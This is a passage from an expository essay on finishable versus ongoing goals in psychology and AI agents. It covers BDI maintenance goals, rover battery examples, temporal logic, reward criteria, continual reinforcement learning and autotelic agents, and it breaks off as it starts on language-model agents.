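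An experiment could separate these explanations by having someone else complete the puzzle during the interruption and leave an unsolved one beside it. A person who wanted that particular puzzle finished should ignore both, while a person with a lingering tendency to do puzzles should start the new one. Some results suggest that the finished state matters. About 73% of people in one study went back to a jigsaw, and 91% of children in another went back to building a toy house, compared with about half of the students stringing beads or tracing shapes. A jigsaw has a more obvious finished state than a traced shape, but it is also more fun, and these comparisons come from separate studies with different people.

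In 1982, Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala found that people were less likely to resume an interrupted jigsaw if they had expected to be paid for taking part. They proposed that payment replaced the goal of completing the puzzle with the goal of participating, which people had already achieved when the session ended. On this view, whether a task still needs finishing depends on the person's goal as well as the state of the task.

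### Dividing films into events

Defenders of goals can also point to how easily people divide behaviour into parts. In 1973, Darren Newtson asked people to watch films of everyday behaviour and press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Viewers tend to choose similar moments, agreeing much more than chance would predict, though some mark many more events than others. But chance is a low standard. In a five-minute film, two people who each pressed ten times at random would press in the same second only about once in every three films, since 10 × 10/300 is about 0.33. Viewers can therefore agree more than chance predicts and still disagree a good deal.

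In 2001, Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and Gowri Iyer had people divide films of activities such as making a bed and assembling a saxophone twice, once into large events and once into small ones. The boundaries of the large events tended to fall close to boundaries of small ones. This resembles the hierarchy that Miller, Galanter and Pribram attributed to Plans, in which a large unit ends when the last of its smaller units does. In another study that year, Zacks and colleagues scanned people's brains while they simply watched films, and found that activity changed around the moments the same people later marked as boundaries. The instruction to mark boundaries therefore can't be the only reason people divide films into events.

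But observers may be imposing the boundaries themselves. Newtson found that viewers switched to smaller units after an actor did something unexpected, although they had learned nothing new about how the actor's earlier behaviour was organised. In 2004, Zacks showed people animations of two simple shapes, including some animations in which the shapes moved at random. Viewers divided even the random movement into events, partly according to changes in how the shapes moved, although the shapes had no goal. Zacks and colleagues have since proposed that people perceive a boundary when what happens next becomes harder to predict. A sudden turn has this effect, and achieving a goal often does too, because an actor who has just made a bed could do many things next.

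Viewers would probably divide Pengi's play into the steps of a plan too, although Pengi stores no plan. To show that actors themselves divide their behaviour where viewers do, researchers would need evidence from the actors. For example, they could interrupt people just before and just after the moments that viewers mark, and compare how often those people resume what they were doing.

### Which claims the evidence supports

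The devaluation experiments strongly support one of the planning model's four claims, that behaviour is directed at outcomes. They don't show that behaviour comes from executing plans, and the rats that dropped only the second of two actions are evidence against a simple version of that claim. Resuming an interrupted task doesn't require a stored plan either, because the unfinished work can show what remains, as a half-finished jigsaw does.

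The resumption studies give moderate support to the claim that outcomes can be finished, at least for the short, self-contained tasks experimenters tend to choose. The support would be stronger if people returned less often to equally enjoyable tasks that have no end, such as doodling. The film studies show that observers find it natural to describe behaviour as a series of completed actions. This may help explain the planning model's appeal, but on their own the studies don't support any of the model's claims about the actor.

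These results don't show that learning can be finished. The experimenter deliberately withholds the food during the test, so an overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever for devalued food may only seem to have stopped learning about the lever. Once the food returns, the rat can learn from it again.

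## A rover's battery: programming goals that are never complete

Devaluing a food can't show whether a rat's goal ends with one pellet, but a programmer has to specify whether an agent's goal ends. At first, programmers of software agents wrote mostly finishable goals. Yao, Alechina and Logan note in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* that earlier methods for managing an agent's interacting tasks handled simple achievement goals and only in some cases maintenance goals. Programmers therefore had to fit ongoing goals into systems designed for finishable ones.

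### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many of these systems follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed around 1990. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the world, goals it would like to accomplish (its desires), and goals it has adopted together with plans for reaching them (its intentions). It usually takes its plans from a library instead of constructing them. A step in a plan may be another goal, and the agent chooses a plan for that goal only when it reaches that step.

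An agent could also have plans but no stored goals, like the washing machine whose designer wanted clean clothes. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) object that such an agent is often too inflexible for a changing world, since its plans may fail for reasons the designer did not foresee. They define a goal as a set of preferred histories that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". The requirement that the agent choose excludes the stone rolling downhill.

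### The life of a goal

In the scheme that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, an agent adopts a goal, keeps it suspended until the agent has the resources to pursue it, and then makes it active. The agent may suspend the goal again if something more important comes up. It drops the goal after achieving it or concluding that it is impossible or no longer relevant.

A more detailed version comes from Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*. Their example is a team of robots searching for survivors of an air crash. Getting a survivor to the base is an achievement goal with a success condition and a failure condition. While the goal is active, the robot works through a cycle:

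1. Check both conditions, and drop the goal if either is true.
2. Choose a plan, or drop the goal if there is none.
3. Execute the plan while continuing to monitor both conditions.
4. When the plan fails or runs out of steps, go back to the first step.

If this robot completes its first plan but believes the survivor is still not at the base, it chooses another plan, which a simple STRIPS executive would not do.

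Agent programmers call searching an area a perform goal. As in the plan-as-program idea, the robot has finished it once a plan for it has run to the end. If the robot receives this goal three times, it will search three times. Three copies of the same achievement goal may take only one round of work, because the first success can satisfy all three.

The robot also has a maintenance goal of keeping its battery adequately charged. Much of the time this goal is in a waiting state, in which the robot monitors the charge but executes no plan to maintain it. When the charge falls too low, the robot adopts a recovery goal, such as recharging, which is always an achievement goal. Once the robot has recharged, it drops the recovery goal and returns the maintenance goal to the waiting state. This cycle can repeat forever. The waiting state thus provides the monitoring that a restarting TOTE unit needs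 during its pauses.

In this design, the robot also drops a maintenance goal if the recovery goal fails. If the robot found no plan for recharging, perhaps because another robot was using the charger, it would stop monitoring its battery. A designer could instead return the maintenance goal to the waiting state, but would then have to prevent the robot from repeating the failed recovery endlessly.

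### Eventually, always and always eventually

Temporal logic, which adds words for time to ordinary logic, lets us state the difference between these goals exactly. Each formula is true or false of an entire infinite history.

| Formula | Read aloud | Example | What a finite record can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇*p* | Eventually *p*: *p* is true now or at some later time | The rover reaches site A | That it is true |
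| □*p* | Always *p*: *p* is true now and at every later time | The battery never runs flat | That it is false |
| □◇*p* | Always eventually *p*: at every time, *p* is true then or later | The rover keeps getting back to full charge | Neither |

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write an achievement goal as ◇*p* and a maintenance goal as □*p*. For an agent that waits until *p* fails and then makes it true again, they give the formula □(¬*p* → ◇*p*), which means that whenever *p* is false, it will later be true. This is equivalent to □◇*p*, because "eventually *p*" already holds whenever *p* is true. It is much weaker than □*p*, since a rover whose battery was flat for 1,000 days and then charged for one would satisfy it if that cycle repeated forever.

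Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) considered stability, a notion from the theory of discrete event systems, too strong for the maintenance goals of software agents, so they proposed a weaker standard called maintainability. In a version that Chitta Baral and others developed later, the agent has to restore the condition within *k* steps, provided nothing interferes during them. An agent that has to keep a mailbox empty can meet this standard even if it falls behind whenever many messages arrive, but not if it leaves the mailbox full for 1,000 days while no messages arrive.

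Some goals combine achievement with maintenance. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, describe an assistant that books meetings. Getting a meeting into everyone's diary once is not enough, because diaries change. They write the goal as

◇(scheduled ∧ (available U held)),

where U stands for "until". Read aloud, it says that eventually the meeting is scheduled and the participants stay available until it takes place. If someone drops out, the assistant can still satisfy the formula by arranging a new time. The goal includes maintenance but is finishable, because the meeting ends it.

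The same assistant must not book travel until someone approves the budget. Dastani and colleagues define "until" so that this formula also requires the approval to come eventually. If nobody ever approves the budget, the assistant would fail its goal even though it correctly waited.

### A rover that turns back too late

Suppose a rover's battery holds 100 units of charge. Reaching site A from base uses 35 units, reaching site B uses 20 more, and driving back uses as much as driving out. Under a reactive rule, the rover returns to base when its charge falls below 40.

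| Place | Charge on arrival | Cost of the way home | Has the rule fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 0 | No |
| Site A | 65 | 35 | No |
| Site B | 45 | 55 | No |

At B the rule has not fired, but the rover can no longer get home. Even if it turned round at once, it would stop 10 units short of base.

Under a proactive rule, the rover projects its charge before each trip. At A, it calculates that it would reach B with 45 units and need 55 to get home, so it does not go to B. It can still return home from A with 30 units to spare.

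Raising the threshold to 50 would also make the reactive rule safe, provided the rover checks its charge while driving. A rover that has used 50 units can't be more than 50 units from base, so the 50 it has left will always get it home. On the way to B, it would turn back 15 units beyond A. But it would also turn back when it was only 5 units from base with 50 units left, even though it could spend up to 45 of them on work nearby and still return.

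The proactive rule avoids this waste but depends on the rover's estimates. Suppose another site takes 10 units of charge to reach from A. The rover expects to arrive with 55 units and need 45 to get home, so it goes. If soft sand makes that stretch take 16 units each way, the rover arrives with 49 units and needs 51 to get home.

### How far ahead to look

In a lookahead semantics, an agent with a maintenance goal predicts where an action could lead before taking it, and rejects the action if it would violate the goal. Dastani and colleagues assume that their agents can maintain conditions this way, so that the conditions never fail and need no recovery.

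How far ahead the agent has to look depends on how the programmer words the condition. If the condition is that the charge stays above zero, a rover at A that looks one trip ahead predicts that it will have 45 units at B, and it won't find a problem unless it also considers the trip home. Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation, because a rover with four possible moves at every step has about a million possible sequences of 10 moves and about a trillion of 20.

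A better condition is that the charge covers the way home. This avoids most of the search, because the rover needs to look only one trip ahead. From any state that meets the condition, it can at least go home safely and recharge. If it starts in such a state and only ever moves to another one, it will satisfy "always" without examining an unlimited future. The programmer has done some of the lookahead in advance, much as Agre and Chapman did when they wired Pengi.

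Lookahead can also rule out every way of reaching an achievement goal. A return trip to B uses 110 units, so the rover can't complete it even on a full battery. It has to violate the maintenance goal, drop the goal of reaching B, or revise that goal, for example by photographing B from 50 units out. If the programmer provides for none of these, the rover may keep B on its list forever without being allowed to go there.

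Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, consider it rational to suspend or abort an achievement goal in such a case, instead of knowingly letting the maintenance goal fail. Whether to suspend or abort depends on the conflict. Suppose site C is 30 units from base and 40 from A. Visiting A and C in one trip would use 105 units, but separate trips would use 70 and 60, so the rover should suspend one of these goals until it has recharged. It should abort the goal of visiting B.

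Always putting the maintenance goal first is a design choice. For a robot carrying a crash survivor, it might be acceptable to run the battery flat to get the person to the base.

### Reactive and proactive rovers compared

Simon Duff, James Harland and John Thangarajah introduced proactive maintenance goals for BDI agents in 2006, using a simulated Mars rover. Wu, Yao and colleagues compared the two methods from that work with two of their own in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (2023). Their rover moved around a 20 by 20 grid with a charging depot in the centre. Its battery held 40 units, each move used one unit, and it had to visit between 1 and 15 randomly chosen cells.

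Duff's reactive rover headed for the depot as soon as its charge fell to 20. His proactive rover estimated whether it would have to turn back before reaching its next cell, and if so, recharged first. The two newer methods, one reactive and one proactive, chose each move by simulating many random continuations.

All four methods visited every cell, so Wu and colleagues compared how much charge they used, averaged over 100 runs. Duff's reactive rover used the most, followed by his proactive rover. Both newer methods used less, especially when there were many cells to visit, and the newer proactive method used the least.

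None of the rovers ran much risk of getting stranded. A threshold of 20 is half the battery, which is the safe setting for a reactive rule, so the experiment measures the extra moves that caution requires and provides little evidence about danger. For example, a rover with 20 units left might be 5 moves from the depot, with its next cell 3 moves further out. Visiting the cell and then going home would take 11 moves, but going home first, then visiting the cell and returning, would take 21.

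The newer reactive method also beat the older proactive one. In this task, scheduling the visits well seems to have mattered more than anticipating a low battery. The proactive methods had the advantage that every move used exactly as much charge as they predicted. When a designer can't predict consumption, Wu and colleagues advise a more conservative condition, such as a minimum charge that is always enough for the rover to get back.

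The rover's battery goal had no natural end, but the experiment had one because the rover had nothing more to do once it had visited all its cells and no condition was violated. Wu and colleagues treat waiting as the best way for an agent with no other goals to maintain its present state. An agent built on the Dynamics of Action would already be doing something else.

### Half complete, then a fifth complete

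BDI agents can use estimates of progress to choose between goals, for example by finishing a nearly complete goal first. A maintenance goal is never complete in this sense. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) therefore gives "complete" two new meanings. A goal is permanently complete when it is no longer relevant and the agent can stop maintaining its condition. It is recovery complete when the agent has restored the condition after a violation.

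In one example, a rover has to keep its battery at 30% or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. At the start, the battery goal is 0% permanently complete. When the charge drops below 30%, the goal is 0% recovery complete, and it becomes 100% recovery complete once the rover has recharged. Exploring the rock meets one of the two conditions for giving up the battery goal, so the goal is then 50% permanently complete.

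The rover then finds four targets in the canyon. The rock is now one of five things to explore, and permanent completeness falls to 20%, though the rover has lost nothing. (Thangarajah and colleagues write that the goal's relevance falls to 20%, but by their own definition its relevance rises to 80%.)

Each measure's end point comes from a goal that can be finished: exploration for permanent completeness, and recharging for recovery completeness. If the rover had to keep its battery charged indefinitely, with no exploration to finish, permanent completeness would stay at 0% however well the rover did this.

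Neither measure shows how well the rover has kept the condition so far. A designer could track this by recording the share of time the condition held. If the charge was below 30% for 2 of the last 50 hours, the score would be 96%. This score needs no end point and resembles the average reward that some learning systems use.

### Why practice can't guarantee success

So far, the rover has had estimates of how much charge each trip uses. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions serve its objective. Researchers want to guarantee that after a certain amount of practice, the agent will very probably have found a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is almost as good as the best one. The amount of practice may depend on the number of states and actions and on how strong the guarantee is, but not on the unknown probabilities in the environment.

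In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee for a temporal-logic objective unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met it. In 2022, Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that the guarantee is impossible for safety objectives, which include "always *p*".

Suppose a rover has to take one of two routes every day, and its goal is never to break down. One route is safe. On the other, it breaks down for good with a small probability *q* each day. The rover is certain to succeed if it always takes the safe route, but if it always takes the other, its probability of success is zero, because it will eventually break down however small *q* is.

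The learner does not know which route is which. Suppose it can practise for *N* days, with a new rover after every breakdown. The chance that it sees a breakdown is at most *Nq*. If *N* is a million and *q* is one in 100 million, this is at most 1%. If the learner sees no breakdown, the two routes look identical and it can only guess. Practising for longer would help in this world, but for any *N* chosen in advance there is another world in which *q* is too small for *N* days to be enough.

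A deadline removes the problem, for example if the rover only has to survive the next 1,000 days. With *q* at one in 100 million, the risky route has about a one in 100,000 chance of causing a breakdown in that time, so a wrong guess hardly matters. If *q* were one in 100,000, the risk would be about 1%, but a learner that spent half of its million days on that route would see about five breakdowns and could then avoid it.

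Finishable goals have the same learning problem if they lack a deadline. Suppose the rover has to enter one of two canyons and can't leave. Only one canyon contains a certain mineral, and a rover there finds it with probability *q* each day. Eventually finding the mineral is a finishable goal, but if *q* is small enough, the rover probably won't learn which canyon to choose even after a million days of practice.

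The theorems concern guarantees that hold in every possible environment, so a learner may still do well in the one it faces. Researchers have also got round them by adding an assumption or narrowing the goal. For example, if a designer knows that any breakdown risk is either zero or at least one in 1,000 per day, about 4,600 days without a breakdown would rule out a risky route with 99% confidence. In 2025, Rupak Majumdar, Mahmoud Salamati and Sadegh Soudjani published an algorithm that limits how far the learner can be from the best policy after a finite number of episodes. The algorithm requires information about which transitions are possible, which the learner can get from practice if the designer supplies a minimum probability for each possible transition.

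Also in 2025, Milad Kazemi and colleagues showed how an agent can learn in one continuous run, without restarting after failures. Their method requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent breakdowns. It also works only for goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. A rover could use it to learn to keep returning to full charge, but not to learn never to run flat, because running flat once would violate that goal.

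## Two reward loops: reinforcement learning with and without an end

In most reinforcement learning, success is a matter of degree, whereas a temporal-logic goal is either true or false of a rover's whole history. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It tries to learn a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, and the designer has to decide what "over time" means.

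An episodic task, such as a game of backgammon, ends and restarts, while in a continuing task the interaction never ends. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives routing internet packets and controlling the temperature in a data centre as examples of continuing tasks.

### Adding up rewards

In an episode of *n* steps, the obvious score is the total reward:

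*G* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

In a continuing task, this total can grow without limit, so an agent earning 1 per step and an agent earning 2 per step would both score infinity. One remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

Another is to score the average reward per step over an unlimited run:

*r̄* = the limit of (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n* as *n* grows

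Suppose an agent stands at a junction. If it goes left, it gets a reward of 1 and is back at the junction one step later. If it goes right, it takes a five-step loop back to the junction and gets a reward of 10 on the fifth step. Either way, it then chooses again.

| Score | Always left | Always right | Better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 2 | Right |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | Left |
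| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 16 | Right |
| Total over a four-step episode | 4 | 0 | Left |

The discounted return is 1/(1 − γ) for the left loop and 10γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) for the right. They are equal when γ is about 0.74, so raising γ from 0.7 to 0.8 would reverse the agent's preference even though the environment is the same. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar example, in which a printer loop averages 1 per step and a mail loop averages 2. A discounting agent chooses the printer loop whenever γ is below about 0.80.

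The left loop is better in a four-step episode because the episode ends just before the right loop gives its reward. In a nine-step episode, the agent does best by going right once and then left four times, for a total reward of 14. An agent that knows when the episode will end therefore changes its behaviour near the end, as the heating agent with a midnight deadline does.

Discounting has the same effect on expected reward as a random ending. Suppose rewards keep their full value, but after each step the interaction stops for good with probability 1 − γ. The agent then gets its second reward with probability γ and its third with probability γ², so its expected total equals the discounted return. With γ at 0.5, the interaction lasts two steps on average, and the agent has only a 6% chance of reaching the fifth step of the right loop, so it goes left.

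### What average reward leaves out

Researchers commonly use discounting for continuing tasks, but Naik and colleagues think this is a mistake. In a small problem, an agent can store the best action for every state in a table, and some policy will be best from every state. Large problems need a compact policy, such as a neural network of limited size, which can't represent every table. One compact policy may then do better from some states and a second from others, and discounting doesn't determine which is better overall. Average reward gives each policy a single number by which to compare them.

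An obvious fix is to average a policy's discounted returns over the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Naik and colleagues point out that the discount rate then doesn't affect which policy is best. With γ at 0.5, the discounted returns from the five positions on the right loop are 0.65, 1.29, 2.58, 5.16 and 10.32. Their average is 4, compared with 2 for the left loop, so the right loop is twice as good, just as it is under average reward. The discounting agent goes left because it evaluates the right loop only from the junction, where the reward is furthest away.

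If γ is high enough, the best discounted policy also has the best average reward. But how high it needs to be depends on how long actions take to have consequences in that environment, which the designer may not know. Many learning methods also become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Average reward suits finishable goals badly, because rewards received only a finite number of times don't affect it. An agent that goes left a million times and right ever after still has an average reward of 2. If posting a letter earns 1,000 once, it adds nothing to the average, so the agent has no reason to post it. A designer who wants an agent to look after a data centre and also complete occasional one-off jobs would need to score those jobs another way.

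A trial of fixed length can also be misleading. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that one policy can stay ahead throughout a trial of any length and still be clearly worse in the long run. For example, suppose an agent must commit to one of two machines. Machine A starts by paying 1 per step. At each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and, once stopped, a 1 in 4,000 chance of starting again. Machine B pays 1 whenever A does not. In the long run A pays only 20% of the time, but its expected total stays ahead of B's for about the first 1,950 steps.

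### Episodes with an endless tail

Researchers can write episodic and continuing tasks in the same notation by adding an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. The agent enters this state when an episode ends. Four trips round the left loop then produce the rewards 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which still add up to 4. Formally, the agent never stops acting, but its actions in the absorbing state have no effect.

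The average reward of this sequence is zero, so the average-reward criterion needs another way to represent episodes. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends modelling the episodes as repeating. If the agent returns to the junction after every fourth step, the average reward is 1 for the left loop and 0 for the right.

These conventions weaken the claim that reinforcement learning excludes ongoing activity. In this notation, endless interaction is the general case, and an episode is a special case in which all rewards after some point are zero. Designers can often write the same task either way. To teach an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, they can end the episode when the pole falls and give a reward of 1 for every step before that. They can also make the task continuing by standing the pole up again after each fall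 and giving a penalty of 1 for the fall. If the continuing version uses discounting, the agent should keep the pole up for as long as possible in both versions. As with "run to the store", the end point depends partly on how the task is described.

An end condition also gives an agent no reason to hurry. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise, every escape scores 1, however long it takes. To encourage speed, the designer has to discount later rewards or add a small penalty for each step.

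### When the best agents never stop learning

Critics have a stronger case against the way researchers usually treat learning. A program for playing Go typically plays a vast number of games, finds a good policy and stops learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call it a dogma to treat learning as the search for a solution, and urge researchers to study endless adaptation too. They therefore reject the planning model's premise that learning can be finished, at least as a general assumption. They also question whether rewards can express every goal. Using rewards requires ranking any two outcomes, but a person may have no common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

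A formal definition of endless learning comes from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. It has four parts:

- A history *h* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An agent λ is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next action after each history.
- A basis *B* is a set of simpler agents, for example one for each possible setting of a neural network's weights.
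- A learning rule σ selects a member of the basis after each history, so the agent's behaviour is λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*).
- The agent reaches the basis if, after some history *h* that can occur, there is a member *b* of *B* such that λ(*hh*′) = *b*(*hh*′) for every continuation *h*′ that can follow. From then on, it behaves as if it had stopped learning.

A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning, meaning that none of them ever reaches the basis.

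The original two loops do not meet this definition if the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", because "always right" is already best. But if the loops swap sides at random, about once every 1,000 steps, either fixed policy averages 1.5. An agent that takes 20 steps to notice each swap and then switches sides averages about 1.98. Since it has to keep switching, the problem is now continual.

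Abel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ten small grid worlds that shared the same squares but had different walls and rewards. At each step, the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another, and the agent could not see which world it was in. One learner always gave new experience the same weight, while the other gradually reduced that weight to zero. The learner with the constant weight earned more reward on average over 250 runs. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising, so the experiment illustrates the definition more than it supports it.

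### Can a fixed rule do the adapting?

When the loops swap sides, an agent can do very well with one fixed rule, which is to switch sides after a reward of 1 and stay after a reward of 10. If the basis includes this rule, an excellent agent can reach the basis and stop learning. Abel and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, every continual learning problem would stop being one under some other choice of basis.

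They deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, and they add that in practice the basis is far from arbitrary because computing power and memory limit what designers can build. This is a reasonable answer for engineers, but it means that whether the best agents ever stop learning depends on the kind of agent as well as the problem. A larger agent in the same world might be able to stop.

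*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a changing world can be treated as a fixed one that is partly hidden from the agent. Instead of saying that the loops change sides, one can say that the world's laws never change and the agent can't see which side currently has the better loop. The standard formalism can handle hidden facts of this kind, so a changing world is not enough to show that the formalism excludes endless adaptation. In a large world, though, the hidden part may be far too complicated for any real agent to represent, and the agent would still have to keep revising a rough approximation.

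Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, object that the definition is too weak, because an agent can meet it by switching among a few policies forever without learning anything new. If the environment keeps returning to the same configurations, an agent with enough memory could learn a policy for each and then stop learning. They conclude that an agent must keep learning forever only if it keeps facing new challenges. The swapping loops support this conclusion, since an agent that has seen two swaps has little left to learn.

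### Four foundations and their replacements

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that researchers can't simply add endless learning to the existing framework, because the framework's parts support one another. For example, a benchmark with a clear best policy encourages researchers to look for algorithms that find that policy.

| Usual foundation | Objection | Replacement |
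|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, usually with the assumption that the agent can revisit states | The real world doesn't let an agent return to an earlier state | An environment that can depend on the entire history |
| The product of learning is a finished policy or other stored result | A finished policy would be the end of learning | Behaviour in response to experience, with no separate training and testing |
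| Expected sum of rewards | Estimating it requires repeated restarts or reversible actions | Hindsight rationality |
| Episodic benchmarks | They reward agents for finding a fixed solution | Benchmarks without resets, which they call for but don't supply |

Hindsight rationality compares an agent with systematic changes to its own behaviour, called deviations, such as "always go right". At each of *T* moments, the evaluator asks how much reward the deviation would have earned from there, and subtracts what the agent's own learning rule would have earned. The average of these differences is the agent's regret:

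regret = (1/*T*) × Σₜ (return with the deviation from moment *t* − return without it)

An agent is hindsight rational if its regret goes to zero for every deviation in a chosen set. An agent that always goes left in the original loops fails this test when γ is 0.9. "Always right" would have returned 16 from the junction instead of 10, so the agent's regret stays at about 6. When γ is 0.5, its regret is negative and it passes. Under hindsight rationality, the designer therefore still influences how far ahead the agent should look.

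Bowling and Elelimy respond to three objections to evaluating agents by regret. The first is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They reply that an agent whose choices include enough randomness will sometimes act as the deviation would have, and an evaluator can reweight those cases to estimate what it would have earned. The second is that an agent following the deviation would have ended up in different situations. They accept this but argue that it is still informative to ask what the agent should have done in the situations it did meet. The third is that regret can't rank two agents, because each meets different situations. They concede this and suggest that leaderboards may still need expected discounted reward.

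A rover that takes a reckless route in its first week and breaks down for good still counts as hindsight rational. After the breakdown, no deviation would earn more than what the rover actually does, so its average regret goes to zero. The measure can show that an agent makes good use of its situation, but a designer who cares how the agent got into that situation needs another measure.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

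The argument for endless learning has so far been mostly conceptual, but there is also experimental evidence that methods designed for learning once can degrade when learning continues. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, and engineers usually freeze the weights before using it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when networks keep learning instead. With standard methods, they gradually lost plasticity (the ability to learn new things) until they learned no better than a shallow network.

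In one test, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of photograph from the ImageNet collection, then two new kinds, and so on. In a 2023 version of the work, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. The network had become worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from the one researchers already knew about, that networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

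*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms, which don't always occur together. Some units "die", meaning they output zero for every input, and training then stops changing them. Weights may grow very large. The network's internal features may also become so similar that they carry little separate information. Remedies include different network designs, periodic resets of part or all of the network, and Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing units that contribute almost nothing. Periodic resets in effect divide learning into episodes, even when the task has none.

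Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, mention remedies from 2025 that control the weights, use wave-like features in place of ordinary units, or reduce unintended changes in a network's predictions. They also criticize the standard tests for switching tasks abruptly, whereas real conditions often change gradually. For instance, the word "sick" acquired the meaning "cool" while keeping its old one.

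Liu and Mou compared abrupt and gradual task changes in four artificial settings, two with images and two with text. One method gradually replaces examples from the old task with examples from the new one. With 1,000 examples and a step of 10%, the network would train on 900 old and 100 new examples, then on 800 and 200, and so on. Other methods blend the images or the correct answers. Liu and Mou report that gradual change greatly reduces plasticity loss.

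Their explanation treats training as moving downhill on a landscape of errors. An abrupt change of task replaces the landscape, and the network may get stuck in a shallow dip. If the landscape shifts gradually, the network can follow its valley. They prove a version of this, but they assume that each small change only shifts and slightly distorts the landscape, so the new valley is as deep as the old one. The proof therefore doesn't cover tasks for which the old solution has no equally good successor. Blending examples can also help networks generalise, which may account for some of the benefit in those versions.

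If the result holds up, the older tests exaggerate the problem for an agent whose surroundings change slowly, but not for a robot that someone moves to another building. In both cases, the experiments show that widely used methods work best when learning has an end, not that learning can never be finished. This is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to keep learning after deployment.

Preserving plasticity is only part of what such an agent needs. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) propose ten desirable properties, including retaining old skills within fixed limits on memory and computation. They rule out resets during evaluation because a reset could refill an exhausted resource or rescue an agent from its mistakes. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten properties.

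### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also pursue finishable goals without running out of them. Sigaud and colleagues build on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent's policy and reward both depend on its current goal. If the goal is to reach a certain door, the agent gets its reward there, and the same policy can take it to a different door when the goal changes. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it generates its own goals.

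Describing a stroll as a series of lamp posts left open what supplies the next one. In an autotelic agent, a goal generator supplies the next goal. An efficient generator typically picks goals just beyond what the agent can already do, so each success makes new goals available. Designers can also make such an agent teachable by letting people influence which goals it adopts.

Generating goals forever doesn't guarantee anything new, because the agent could keep choosing from the same short list. Sigaud and colleagues therefore define a process as open-ended if, however long it has run, it will eventually produce something an observer considers new. This has the same "always eventually" form as the rover's goal of returning to full charge. They acknowledge that one would have to wait forever to be sure that a process meets this definition.

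The definition also depends heavily on the observer. An agent that counts to 10, then to 11, then to 12 has an endless series of new finishable goals, but most people would soon lose interest. Sigaud and colleagues suggest requiring more substantial novelty, or new kinds of goal as well as new goals. Neither suggestion includes a way to measure whether a goal is interesting.

An endless supply of goals doesn't require endless learning either. In a stable environment, an agent might eventually learn to achieve, on the first attempt, any goal its generator could produce. It would then keep achieving goals with nothing left to learn.

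The generator also affects what the agent does between goals. Suppose the agent at the junction gives itself the goal of collecting 4 units of reward, starts again from zero after each success, and tries to complete as many goals as possible. It completes a goal every four steps if it goes left and every five if it goes right, because the surplus from the reward of 10 doesn't count toward the next goal. So it goes left and earns half as much reward as it could. If its goals were for 10 units, it would go right, completing one every five steps instead of every ten. Goal size has the same kind of effect here as episode length or the discount rate.

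An autotelic agent combines the two models, because each of its goals has an end condition but the process that generates them does not. The agent keeps going after it completes a goal, so a designer who wants it to stop has to give the goal generator an end condition too, or provide a way to switch the agent off.

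## Language-model agents left running for weeks

Unlike autotelic agents, most agents built on language models stop after a task unless something restarts them. People still give them ongoing duties, such as watching the news for a month or running a shop, and researchers have begun to test how well the agents perform these duties.

### How the usual loop ends

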